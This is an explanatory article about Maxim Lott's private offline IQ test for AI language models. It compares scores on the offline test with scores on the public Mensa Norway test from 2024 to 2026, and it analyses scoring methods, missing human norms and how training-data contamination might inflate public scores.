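# Maxim Lott's offline IQ test for AI models

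## Why Lott wrote a private test and how it was built

Maxim Lott's offline IQ test is a private set of pattern puzzles for AI language models. Lott, a journalist, introduced it in September 2024 and has kept the puzzles off the internet to keep them out of the data AI companies use to train their models. He uses it alongside the public Mensa Norway test, which he began giving to models in March 2024. He publishes the scores from both on his website, TrackingAI.

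Lott studied economics and mathematics and is an executive producer at Stossel TV, the online network of the libertarian presenter John Stossel, according to *Following the Numbers* (2024) in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). He got his start at ABC News, according to Reason's *Maxim Lott*. He writes a newsletter, Maximum Truth, and runs Election Betting Odds, a site that converts election betting prices into percentages. TrackingAI began as a way to show the political leanings of chatbots. Lott explains on the site, *Tracking AI*, that he paid for it himself and hired a computer science graduate to write the code. TrackingAI is a small side project with correspondingly thin documentation.

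### IQ scores and matrix puzzles

An IQ score gives a person's standing among other people. By convention the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15. Jaš (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, a conference paper that uses TrackingAI's scores, writes the conversion as

IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the share of the population that the person outscores, and Φ⁻¹ turns that share into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. Someone who outscores 84% of people is one standard deviation up, at 115. A score of 145 is three standard deviations up, and only about one person in 740 gets that far.

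The test Lott borrowed comes from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the society for people whose IQ is in the top 2%. Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* is free and online, with 35 puzzles and a 25-minute limit. In the practice example, the test-taker sees a grid of nine boxes, one of them empty, and picks which of six shapes, A to F, completes the pattern. All the shapes are black and each row repeats a single shape, which is enough to determine the answer. The real puzzles get harder as they go. Each is worth one point and wrong answers aren't penalized, so guessing is better than leaving a puzzle blank. Mensa Norway only gives IQ scores from 85 to 145.

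Mensa puts little weight on the result. Mensa Norway's *IQ testing* describes the online version as practice, separate from the supervised test that can lead to membership. Mensa International, which uses the same practice test with permission, labels its version entertainment and credits the questions and scoring to Olav Hoel Dørum.

Puzzles of this kind, usually called matrices, require no vocabulary or schooling, which makes them an interesting test for a language model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had already scored very high on other IQ tests. *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE* lists its IQ as 152, based on work by the researcher David Rozado, and cites the clinical psychologist Eka Roivainen, who measured a verbal IQ of 155 for ChatGPT. But verbal tests depend largely on knowledge, which gives an advantage to a model trained on a huge amount of text. A grid of unfamiliar shapes should remove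 most of that advantage.

### Putting the pictures into words

Lott first showed several matrix tests to AI models as pictures, and every model failed. When he read ChatGPT-4's answers, he noticed that the logic was sometimes right but the model had misread the image. In his post *AIs ranked by IQ* (March 2024), he tried to separate reasoning errors from misread images. He rewrote all 35 Mensa Norway puzzles as text, aiming for descriptions so exact that a smart blind person could in theory draw each puzzle from them. Text-only models can also attempt these verbalised questions.

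Lott gave each model the whole test twice and averaged the results to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-4, which could not be scored when it had to look at pictures, now averaged 13 right answers out of 35, for an IQ of 85, the lowest score on Mensa Norway's scale. He was halfway through writing the post when Anthropic released Claude 3, which became the first model to pass 100 on his test.

Describing the puzzles in words can make them easier or harder. Whoever writes "a black triangle with a dot inside, pointing left" has already picked out the colour, dot and direction, and noticing such features is part of the task for a person looking at the grid. A description can also make a puzzle harder, since a symmetry that people see at a glance may take a paragraph to state. A model reading text therefore isn't doing quite the same task as the people whose results the IQ scale is supposed to reflect,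 who also had a time limit.

### From right answers to an IQ

Some models did worse than GPT-4, and there Mensa Norway gives no score at all. Lott noticed that each question is worth 3 IQ points near the bottom of the scale, so he carried that rate on downwards. He admitted that this was not by the book. If 13 right gives 85, then none right gives 85 − 3 × 13 = 46, and the whole conversion becomes

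IQ ≈ 46 + 3 × (number right)

A model that picks letters at random will get one puzzle in six right, or 35 ÷ 6 ≈ 5.83 on average. The formula converts that to a chance baseline of 46 + 17.5 = 63.5. Lott told readers to treat this as the starting point for any model that can recognise a multiple-choice question and reply with a letter. A score of 64 therefore isn't evidence of weak reasoning ability, because random guessing would get about the same.

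Luck also affects the score. A random guesser's score on one sitting has a standard deviation of about 2.2 right answers, or 6.6 IQ points. Averaging two sittings reduces that to about 4.7 points, so a model at 68 or 70 may still be guessing. To account for this, Lott simulated a million random guessers and reported the share of them that each model beat over the 70 questions of two sittings. GPT-4 averaged 13 right answers per sitting, or 26 out of 70, which is more than four standard deviations above the 11 to 12 expected from guessing.

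Lott worked out the rate of 3 IQ points per correct answer at the low end of the scale, but later, higher scores also fit it. At that rate, 25 correct answers give an IQ of 121, close to the figure of about 120 that press accounts gave for OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. A perfect 35 gives 151, the same maximum score reported in the headline of NetEase's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026).

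Mensa Norway's own scale, however, runs only from 85 to 145, and the formula reaches 145 at 33 correct answers. The 6 points for the last two puzzles come from the formula alone. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports a score of 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which is outside the range Mensa Norway scores.

### Contamination and the case for secrecy

The deeper weakness of the Mensa Norway test is that it is public, so its questions or answers may be in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model can recall an answer it would otherwise have to work out, and its score then partly measures memory. AI companies gather much of their training data from the web and seldom disclose exactly what they used, so outsiders usually cannot check for contamination.

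Anyone can open the test, but its 35 puzzles are pictures, and only the practice example comes with a written explanation. A model trained mainly on text would have needed a written description or solution from elsewhere on the web to learn about the puzzles.

Lott himself supplied some of that text. His March 2024 post included detailed examples of the verbalised questions, so part of the text version has been online in his own wording since then. According to *o1 has an IQ of ≈120* (2024), an issue of the newsletter What's brewing in AI, his September 2024 article also showed a difficult puzzle that o1 had solved. A handful of published examples could not account for a large rise across 35 puzzles, but newer models have had more chance than older ones to be trained on them, and Lott was publishing comparisons between old and new models.

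The problem became pressing with o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. On September 14, 2024, Lott posted on X that o1 had far outperformed the other AIs, and that he was surprised because there had been no public progress for six months. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reported that o1 answered 25 of 35 questions correctly. The model may have been much better at finding patterns, or OpenAI's newer training data may have included the puzzles when the older models' data did not. The score on the public test could not distinguish between these explanations, so Lott gave all the models a second set of questions that had never been online.

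Lott was not the first to test a model on private questions. *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)* records an August 2023 result in which GPT-4 reached the 99th percentile on a standard creativity test with private questions. Lott's test was unusual mainly because he ran it alongside a public test of the same general type, so that readers could compare each model's two scores.

### What is on record about the offline test

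The Deep Dive reported that Lott created the new questions himself. *AI took a huge leap in IQ* credits "researchers at MaximumTruth.org", but Maximum Truth is Lott's own newsletter, so this is probably the same claim. Jaš calls the set "curated", which could mean that Lott selected some of the puzzles rather than writing them. None of these accounts names a co-author or rules one out.

The Deep Dive describes the test as a new set of puzzles. What's brewing in AI called it an "offline" version of the test, which could mean reworked Mensa puzzles. The Deep Dive's account is more specific and makes better sense of the project, because a model might still answer a lightly altered puzzle from memory.

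CryptoSlate's April 2025 article *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that the offline test has 100 pattern-recognition questions. This is the only figure for the test's length, and it may be right. But Lott's FAQ on TrackingAI gives no number, and the article gets a closely related point wrong, so the figure needs confirmation from Lott before anyone relies on it.

CryptoSlate misdescribed how the models take the test. It wrote that each model sees a statement, chooses one of four replies from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and justifies the choice in two to five sentences, with up to ten attempts if it refuses. This is the procedure for TrackingAI's political survey, whose questions Lott took from the Political Compass, a long-running online quiz. He described the procedure in the FAQ, with a sample statement about whether businesspeople matter more than writers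 and artists. The FAQ still lists an IQ test among the things he hopes to add, so its instructions were written before the site had one. The reply options also don't fit matrix puzzles, which can't be answered with a level of agreement. In the March 2024 version of the IQ test, the model had to pick a letter.

According to that old FAQ entry, the IQ test Lott then had in mind would consist of questions that AIs often get wrong. A test built that way would give models low scores by design, regardless of what they had memorised. No account of the offline test suggests that he picked its puzzles this way, but the FAQ also omits how he chose them.

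The two formats are better documented. TrackingAI lists text and vision versions of some models separately, and the vision versions get the puzzle as a picture. In April 2025, CryptoSlate gave separate text and vision scores for the same model on both tests. In July 2026, *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, still described two question sets, one public and one unpublished, and reported an offline score for a vision version. Each offline puzzle therefore probably exists both as an image and as a written description, as the Mensa Norway puzzles have since March 2024. A model's text and vision scores come from two rather different tasks, so a fair comparison between the public and offline tests has to use the same format for both.

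Lott's original ranking averaged two runs per model, but by April 2025 each published score was the average of a model's seven most recent runs. Averaging more runs makes scores steadier. For a random guesser on a 35-question test, averaging seven independent runs cuts the standard deviation from 6.6 IQ points to about 2.5. CryptoSlate noted that TrackingAI released no standard deviations or confidence intervals with the averages, which makes it hard to tell a real difference of a few points from noise.

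### The missing norms

The largest gap in the record concerns the scale that converts a count of right answers into an IQ. Setting that scale requires norming, which means finding out how people do on the same puzzles. The test-maker recruits a sample that resembles the general population and gives everyone the test under the same conditions. Each raw score then becomes a percentile, and the formula that Jaš quotes turns the percentile into an IQ. If 20 right answers beat 84% of the sample, they give an IQ of 115. On harder puzzles, 14 right answers might be enough for the same IQ.

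Calibrating the upper end of the scale requires many people. A sample of 1,000 would include only one or two with an IQ of 145 or above, so a test-maker with a few dozen volunteers can learn something about scores near 100 but very little about the range where the best models now score.

Privately written IQ tests have had this problem before. *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests* describes the Mega Test, a 48-question test by Ronald Hoeflin that the magazine *Omni* published in 1985. At the magazine's request, more than 150 people took the test in a trial before publication. They all belonged to high-IQ societies, so the trial could check that members of the more selective societies scored higher, but it could not show how an average person would score.

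There is no record of a comparable trial for Lott's offline test. Neither the FAQ nor the accounts by CryptoSlate, The Deep Dive and ETtoday mention human test-takers. The FAQ also doesn't name the author of the puzzles, give the prompt for the IQ tests or include a table that converts right answers into IQ. CryptoSlate complained about the missing scale conversion in 2025, and Jaš, who relied on the scores, listed "the opacity of private offline benchmarks" among the uncertainties in his results.

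An easier alternative to full norming would be for Lott to give both tests to the same group of people and align the two sets of scores, so that an offline score of 100 meant roughly what a Mensa Norway score of 100 means. He could not use AI models in place of people. If some of them had memorised the public puzzles, their inflated public scores would distort the offline scale and hide the effect he wants to detect.

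Without such a step, nobody can say whether the two tests are equally hard, and the press accounts disagree. *AI took a huge leap in IQ* reports that the offline test was "designed to be equivalent in difficulty" to Mensa Norway's, while CryptoSlate called it harder in 2026. The disagreement matters because, if both tests used the same conversion from right answers to IQ, a model with no memory of any puzzle would still score lower on the harder one.

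The chance baseline of 63.5 has the same problem. It is based on 35 questions, six options per question and Lott's extension of the Mensa Norway scale, so it applies to the offline test only if he built and scored that test in the same way. If CryptoSlate is right that the offline test has 100 questions, and each has six options, a guesser would get about 17 right, but TrackingAI's FAQ does not give the conversion from that score to an IQ.

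## Scores on the offline and public tests, 2024 to 2026

*What's brewing in AI* reported that when Lott gave AI models his offline test in September 2024, all of them scored lower than they had on Mensa Norway's public test. OpenAI's o1, which had scored about 120 on the public test, still finished far ahead of the second-best model on the offline test.

The drop for o1 itself is harder to establish. The Deep Dive reported that o1 led the offline test but didn't give its score. Lott put the IQ of AI at that time between 100 and 120, and since 120 was o1's public score, 100 may be roughly its offline one. Diakov's *AI models hit 98th percentile*, apparently written in early 2026, put the best offline score of two years earlier at 92. The offline test didn't exist two years earlier, so the date is loose, but the score may be o1's, since o1 was the top model when Lott introduced the test. These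 figures suggest a gap of somewhere between 20 and 28 points for o1, but this is guesswork, so the table leaves it out.

The table lists the main scores on record, with a gap only where both scores belong to the same version of a model.

| Date | Model | Version | Mensa Norway | Offline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | o1 | text | 120 | lower, no figure | – |
| April 2025 | o3 | text | 136 | 116 | 20 |
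| April 2025 | o1 Pro | text | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | text | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4o | text | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| April 2025 | o1 Pro | vision | 86 | 97 | −11 |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | text | 125 | 110 | 15 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | text | – | 123 | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | vision | 138 | – | – |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | not stated | 147 | – | – |
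| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | text | 150 | – | – |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | vision | 145 | – | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | not stated | – | 130 | – |
| July 2026 (offline), Sept 2026 (Mensa) | GPT-5.6 Sol | see below | 145 | 136 | 9 |
| Sept 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | not stated | 151 | – | – |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | vision | 151 | – | – |

### The pairs from April 2025

The first complete pairs of public and offline scores date from the week OpenAI released o3, when CryptoSlate published TrackingAI's results. o3 led the public test with 136 and scored 116 offline. Among people, a score of 136 would be in the top 1% and 116 in roughly the top 15%.

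GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, has the largest gap between public and offline scores in the table. Its public score of 95 corresponds to about 16 right answers out of 35. Its offline score of 64 is what random guessing would get, if Lott scores both tests on the same scale. GPT-4o therefore looked close to an average person on the public puzzles but may have had no measurable ability on the private ones. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, scored only 9 points lower offline than on the public test, so its lead over GPT-4o was 33 points offline, compared with 11 on the public test.

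The four text models finished in the same order on both tests: o3, o1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o. The public test was therefore enough to show which of them was best at these puzzles, but the gaps between their scores differed between the two tests.

The vision version of o1 Pro reversed the usual pattern, scoring 97 offline and 86 on the public test. If a model gets around half to three-quarters of the puzzles right, and answers each one independently with the same chance of success, its average over seven runs of a 35-question test would have a standard deviation of about 3 IQ points. The difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of about 4.5. This probably overstates the noise, since a real model tends to get the same easy puzzles right every time. By this estimate, Llama 4 Maverick's 9-point difference is at the edge of what chance could produce, and o1 Pro's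 11-point reversal is a little beyond it. Luck is therefore a weak explanation for the reversal, though still a possible one for a single odd result.

### Scores that moved

A model's score can also change a lot from one month to the next. *From OpenAI's o3 to Grok-3 Vision*, a blog repost from June 2025, lists Mensa Norway scores of 133 for o3 and 102 for o1 Pro. The listed score for o3 is close to its April score, but o1 Pro's is 20 points lower, a drop of more than four standard deviations on the estimate above. OpenAI may have changed the model, Lott may have changed how he ran the test, or the repost's number may be wrong.

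If the drop is real, it affects the gap between public and offline scores. The gap for o1 Pro is 15 using its two April scores, but −5 using its June public score of 102 and its April offline score of 107. A gap is therefore less reliable when its two scores come from different dates, and most of the scores from late 2025 onwards don't come in matched pairs.

### Words and pictures

In 2025, the format of the puzzles often affected scores more than whether the puzzles were public. Voronoi (2025) charted TrackingAI's June scores on Mensa Norway, where the ten highest-scoring entries all used text descriptions of the puzzles. When given pictures, GPT-4o scored 63 and Grok-3 Think scored 60, which is no better than guessing. In the June repost, o3 scored 86 with pictures and 133 with descriptions. This 47-point gap is more than twice what o3 lost in April when it moved from public to private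 puzzles.

The August 2025 scores for GPT-5 Pro are not directly comparable. TrackingAI listed it at 123 on the offline test and 138 on Mensa Norway, but the 138 belongs to the vision version. The 15-point gap is the same as Grok 4's (125 minus 110), whose two scores used the same format, but there is no way to tell how much of GPT-5 Pro's gap comes from the change of format.

Press accounts sometimes omit which test a score comes from. IBTimes UK's *Grok-4 Hits 126 IQ and Challenges Gemini 3 Pro* put Grok 4 at 126, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro marginally ahead. The 126 is close to Grok 4's public score from August. But Gemini 3 Pro could hardly have led the public ranking with a score just above 126 when GPT-5 Pro already had 138, so the article may well be about the offline test. The table excludes the score because it is unclear which test it comes from.

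### The public test runs out

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 147 on Mensa Norway in December 2025 and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 141, according to Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI*. In spring 2026, CryptoSlate reported a score of 150 for GPT-5.4 Pro and called it a sharp step up from o3's 136 a year earlier. The new score was 3 points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro's, a difference of one puzzle.

A score of 150 is above Mensa Norway's own range. On Lott's extended scale, it means an average of about 34.7 correct answers out of 35, so GPT-5.4 Pro could have made only two or three mistakes in 245 answers over seven runs.

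Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) instead showed a tie for first in April between the vision version of GPT-5.4 Pro and xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode at 145, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 141. Pulse seems to have left out the text version of GPT-5.4 Pro or checked the scores before TrackingAI listed it. It also gave 135 as the top score of 2025, but GPT-5.2 Pro scored 147 that December.

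By late September, the top models had reached the maximum score on the public test. NetEase reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the vision version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had answered all 35 puzzles correctly in each of their last seven runs, for a score of 151. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 145. Lott was then testing more than 30 models a week, and almost all of them solved the first ten puzzles. Only five solved puzzle 35, and two solved puzzle 33.

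The count for puzzle 33 is a little odd, because GPT-5.4 Pro could have scored 150 in the spring only if it usually solved that puzzle as well. TrackingAI may have dropped the older model from its list by September, or it may count only recent runs. Puzzle 33, the hardest on the test for AI models, is also now on NetEase, a large Chinese news site, along with its answer.

NetEase calculated that about one person in 3,000 would score 151. The calculation is correct for a bell curve, but it isn't based on a sample of people. The article also highlights a rise from 64 to 151 in two and a half years, which compares the worst model of March 2024 with the best of September 2026. The best model in March 2024, Claude 3, had just passed 100, so the top score rose by about 50 points. It might have risen further on a longer test.

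### The offline record in 2026

Offline scores rose more slowly. ETtoday reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra had reached 136 and were the first models to pass 130. Claude Fable 5 was at 130, and GPT-5.6 Luna Max and Claude 4.8 Opus were between 117 and 123. The GPT-5.6 vision versions also scored 136. A year earlier, o3 had scored dozens of points lower on the public test when it had to look at the pictures.

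*GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, covered the same results and noted that public scores had passed 140 long before, while successive flagship models had stalled at 130 offline for a year. Diakov's article reports that a model reached Mensa level offline before GPT-5.6 came out. The two accounts could both be right if that model scored exactly 130, since Mensa's threshold is about 130.

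The July reports also suggest an upper limit for the missing offline scores. If no model before GPT-5.6 had passed 130, then GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro scored at most 130 on the offline test, assuming Lott gave it to them. The gaps between their public and offline scores would be at least 17 and 20 points, about as large as o3's in April 2025. The newest models would then have become much better at both tests without the gap narrowing.

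GPT-5.6 Sol may be the first leading model to have narrowed the gap between public and offline scores. It scored 145 on Mensa Norway in September and 136 offline in July, a difference of 9 points. NetEase didn't specify whether the 145 came from the text or vision version, but both versions scored 136 offline, so the gap is the same either way. The two months between the scores are a bigger problem for the comparison, given what happened to o1 Pro. The public test's ceiling also limits the gap. A model that scores 136 offline can't have a gap of more than 15 points, even if it has memorized the public puzzles.

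No offline score is on record for Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Comparing Fable 5.1's public score of 151 with the 130 of its predecessor, Fable 5, would mix two different models. DoNews' *ClaudeFable5.1* says in one line, without giving a figure, that a new confidential test confirmed the models' reasoning ability. This could be the offline test. If Lott has instead written new puzzles, scores on them won't be directly comparable with the 136 from July.

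### Lott's prediction of 140

In September 2024, when o1's score was 120, Lott predicted, "We should start seeing AIs breaking 140 IQ in 2026." He didn't specify whether he meant the offline or the public test. The Deep Dive called the forecast a huge projection.

His prediction for the Mensa Norway test was right, though slightly too cautious. Both GPT-5.2 models scored above 140 in December 2025, a few weeks before the year it covered began, and by September 2026 NetEase was describing many models above that score.

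The highest recorded score on the offline test is 136, from July 2026, which is 4 points below Lott's forecast. Later models could have reached the forecast score, since those that got every public puzzle right have no published offline results. The offline test is a better check of the forecast than the public test because Lott was forecasting intelligence, and he wrote the private puzzles so that models couldn't answer them from memory.

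### Jaš's trend lines

In Jaš's 2025 analysis of TrackingAI's data, the top score on the public Mensa Norway test rose from about 80 in May 2024 to about 140 in September 2025, an average of 3.75 points a month. The top offline score rose from about 70 to about 125 over the same period, or 3.4 points a month.

Jaš's end points fit the other evidence well, since GPT-5 Pro scored 138 and 123 on the two tests in August 2025. His starting points are less reliable. Claude 3 had already passed 100 on Mensa Norway in March 2024, two months before the date for which Jaš gives a top score of 80. Starting from 100 cuts the rise on the public test to 2.5 points a month. Lott had no offline test in May 2024, so the offline starting value of 70 must come from an older model that he tested later.

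Jaš then projected a Mensa Norway score of 170. That score is impossible on Lott's scale, because it would require 41 right answers and the test has only 35 puzzles.

The offline test is a fairer test of the trend because it has no known ceiling in that range. At 3.4 points a month, the top offline score would have risen from 125 to about 159 in the ten months to July 2026. GPT-5.6 reached 136, a rise of about 1.1 points a month. That matches o3's score on the public test fifteen months earlier.

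## What the gap says about memorisation and reasoning

OpenAI's o1 kept its large lead when Lott switched to private puzzles, which The Deep Dive took as a sign of "a genuine advancement in reasoning". That is good logic, because memorising Mensa Norway's answers doesn't help a model solve other puzzles. But it only explains o1's lead, not why every model's score dropped.

A model may have memorised some of the public puzzles. The offline puzzles may also be harder, or Lott may convert right answers to IQ more strictly. The descriptions or pictures in one test may be easier to follow than those in the other. Luck affects every score as well. For a single model, these add up:

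gap = M + D + P + e

Here M is the number of points that memory adds to the public score, D is the difference in difficulty and norming, P is the difference in presentation, and e is chance. We can't work out four unknowns from a single gap, so o3's 20 points could in principle be all memory or all difficulty. Comparing models helps because D should be about the same for all of them, while M can vary.

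### How much could be luck

If a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 35 puzzles, the number it gets right in one sitting has a standard deviation of √(35 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 2.7, or 8 IQ points at 3 points per puzzle. With seven sittings per test, the standard deviation of a gap is a little over 4 points, so o3's gap of 20 is far too large to be luck of this kind.

Scores do vary about as much as this suggests. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) listed Claude-4 Sonnet at 127 on the Mensa Norway test on June 5, and TrackingAI listed it at 118 about a week later. Among 24 models, chance alone would produce roughly one change that large.

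But repeating the test can't remove the error that comes from Lott's choice of questions. A model that reliably solves some kinds of puzzle and fails others will get nearly the same score every time, and that score depends on how many puzzles of each kind are in the test. If the model's answers never varied, the error would stay at 8 points per test however often Lott repeated it. The gap between two 35-question tests would then have a standard deviation of about 11.5 points, or about 9 if the offline test really has 100 questions. On that assumption, o3's gap is only about two standard deviations. The true error is somewhere between the two estimates.

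*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, gives a measured example of this effect. On average, 28 models scored 3.8 percentage points lower on its 30 public questions than on its 112 unpublished ones. Memorisation would have raised scores on the public questions, which were apparently harder. One percentage point on a 35-question test is worth about one IQ point on Lott's scale, so the same difference in difficulty in his tests would produce a gap of about −4 IQ points.

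### Why the gaps differ between models

GPT-4o's score fell 31 points on the offline test, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell 9. If the offline test were only harder, every model's score should fall by about the same amount. The 22-point difference is calculated from four averages and has a standard deviation of about 6 points from random variation between runs, so such variation is a poor explanation for it.

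A small experiment in *CoEval* (2026) made this kind of comparison by training a model to memorise 200 public science questions and then giving it 100 new ones. It scored 100% on the memorised questions and 74% on the new ones, a gap of 26 points. A model that hadn't been trained on the questions scored 62.5% and 53%, so about 10 points of the gap came from the public questions being easier and about 16 from memorisation.

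If Llama 4 Maverick had memorised none of the puzzles, the same subtraction would attribute 9 points of GPT-4o's gap to difficulty and the other 22 to memorisation. Outsiders don't know whether it had memorised any. If it had, difficulty would account for fewer than 9 points and memorisation for more than 22.

The weak point in this argument is GPT-4o's offline score of 64, which is what a model would get by guessing. A model can't score much below that however hard the puzzles are, so near the bottom of the scale, harder puzzles don't lower every model's score by the same amount. GPT-4o's public score of 95 is about what a model would get by solving the 13 easiest puzzles and guessing the rest. If the offline test has no puzzles that easy, GPT-4o would score 64 there even if it had memorised nothing.

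Llama 4 Maverick's scores fit this explanation poorly. By the same estimate, it could solve about 17 of the public puzzles, only four more than GPT-4o, and about 13 of the offline ones, assuming Lott scores both tests the same way. The offline test would therefore need to include about 13 puzzles that Llama could solve but none that GPT-4o could. Memorisation is a simpler explanation, though Lott could have written such a test by accident.

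Models can differ that much in what they have memorised. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which only continue text, by giving them a few solved examples from a public test and letting them keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, word for word with their answers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%. Marking every reproduced question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 tests by 16.6 points and DeepSeek's by 1.5, and moved ERNIE from first of the four models to last.

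There is a little evidence in GPT-4o's favour. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a public test of academic knowledge, to refer to their subjects indirectly. Six models lost an average of 7 points, but GPT-4o gained slightly. However, GPT-4o had written the new versions, so they may have suited it. DeepSeek-R1 also scored an implausibly low 29% on the original questions, so the set-up may have been faulty.

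### Gains on puzzles that were never public

The offline score rose by 52 points from GPT-4o to o3, and the public score rose by 41. Memorising public puzzles can't have caused the offline rise. Unless the private puzzles leaked or o3 was trained on similar ones, o3 was much better than GPT-4o at working out new patterns.

The larger rise in the offline score is weaker evidence because GPT-4o started at chance, and a score at chance doesn't show how far a model was from solving its first puzzle. Compared with Llama 4 Maverick, which was well above chance on both tests, o3 scored 19 points higher offline and 30 points higher on the public test. So the comparison with GPT-4o can't rule out that memorisation also helped o3's public score.

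Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues at Google found a similar rise on 45 picture puzzles they generated themselves for *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026). The puzzles were based on the logic of matrix tests, and each had five options. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 28.9% right, which was not clearly better than the 20% expected from guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 80.0%.

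Some of that improvement may come from reading the pictures better. The researchers also gave the models algebra problems about balanced scales, once as pictures and once in words. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 28.2% right with pictures and 61.5% with words, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97.4% with both. But the models also got better at reasoning, since scores on the worded version, which requires no vision, rose from 46.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 97.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

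Jaš argued that the public test's steeper rise pointed to contamination. But in his figures, scores rose about 60 points on the public test and 55 offline, a difference that chance variation between runs could easily explain. Correcting his starting value for the public test would make the offline rise the larger one. Jaš also writes that both tests rose by roughly 20 points over the last six months. His fitted lines differ more, rising from 100 to 140 in 11 months on the public test and 14 months offline, but they depend on the same doubtful starting values.

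His other argument, that older models hold up well on the public test because its questions were in their training data, works against the argument from the slopes. If older models had inflated scores, the public line would start too high and look flatter. Contamination could steepen it only if newer models had memorised more than older ones, which they may have. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls that public coding test "increasingly contaminated". But a 5-point difference in Jaš's data isn't evidence that the same thing happened to Mensa Norway's puzzles.

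### The o1 Pro reversal

In April 2025, o1 Pro's gap was 15 points with worded puzzles and −11 with pictures. Memorising written versions of the Mensa puzzles would have helped it with the worded puzzles but perhaps not with the pictures, so the 26-point difference between the two gaps is consistent with contamination.

Another possible explanation is that Lott's own pictures are easier for a model to read than Mensa's. If the two tests differ in how clearly they show the shapes, a gap in vision scores mixes what *AIs ranked by IQ* calls "bad thinking" and "bad vision". The text versions may have the same problem, since one set of descriptions may be clearer than the other.

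Neither memory of the public puzzles nor a harder offline test can explain a negative gap, where a model scores lower on the public test than on the offline one. If the negative gap isn't luck, it must come from how the puzzles are presented or from the particular mix of puzzles, and these can shift a gap by at least 11 points. That is larger than Llama 4 Maverick's whole gap and amounts to most of o1 Pro's text gap.

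### Studies that control for difficulty

The best available comparison of old and new questions comes from mathematics. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used the AIME, an American school competition with new problems every year. It compared models' scores on the 2024 problems, which were widely available online, with their scores on the 2025 problems.

One year's problems may be harder than another's, so the researchers used human contestants' results to correct for this. A model that matched a certain percentile of people on the 2025 AIME should have matched about the same percentile on the 2024 AIME. Many models exceeded that expected result on the 2024 problems, often by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B exceeded it by about 40%. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition. The AIME excess is similar in size to most of the gaps in Lott's scores,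 but Lott has no human results to make the same correction.

Tests with modified coding tasks give similar figures. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on 89 familiar programming tasks and then on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These results were not corrected using human scores, and the changes may have made the tasks harder.

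*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure directly. Singh created 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers, in which the right answer depended on an invented fact that no model could work out. Singh then trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that only one copy had seen the relevant fact for any given task.

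The copies without the fact got about 25% right, the same as guessing. Exposure added 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and programming language. Rewording the tasks barely changed this benefit. When Singh restructured the tasks, exposure still added 2.8 to 5.6 points.

On a 35-question test, 10.7 percentage points is nearly four right answers, or 11 IQ points, which is less than most of the April 2025 gaps. But Singh used much smaller models than o3, turned off their step-by-step reasoning and chose how often they saw each fact, so 11 points isn't necessarily a limit for Lott's test. Singh's result for restructured tasks is more useful. If Lott's offline puzzles are reworked Mensa puzzles, a model could still benefit from having seen the originals, and the gap would understate contamination.

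### What secrecy doesn't rule out

Lott can keep his puzzles off the web, but each test run sends them to the servers of the company that hosts the model. If he tests a company's models weekly, that company has received each puzzle more than a hundred times since September 2024. Whether it could train on them depends on its data policy and the kind of account Lott uses. The prompts presumably don't include the answers, which limits how much a model could gain from training on them, but someone could work the answers out.

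The risk that a model has trained on the puzzles grows with time, so it is smaller for o3's offline score of 116, from seven months after Lott introduced the test, than for GPT-5.6's 136 in July 2026. Balunovic and colleagues reduce this risk by testing models within hours or days of a competition, before a company could plausibly train on the problems. Lott can't do that with a fixed set of private puzzles, but he could add a canary string, a unique marker that appears nowhere else, to his prompts. If a later model could complete the marker, it would probably have trained on those prompts.

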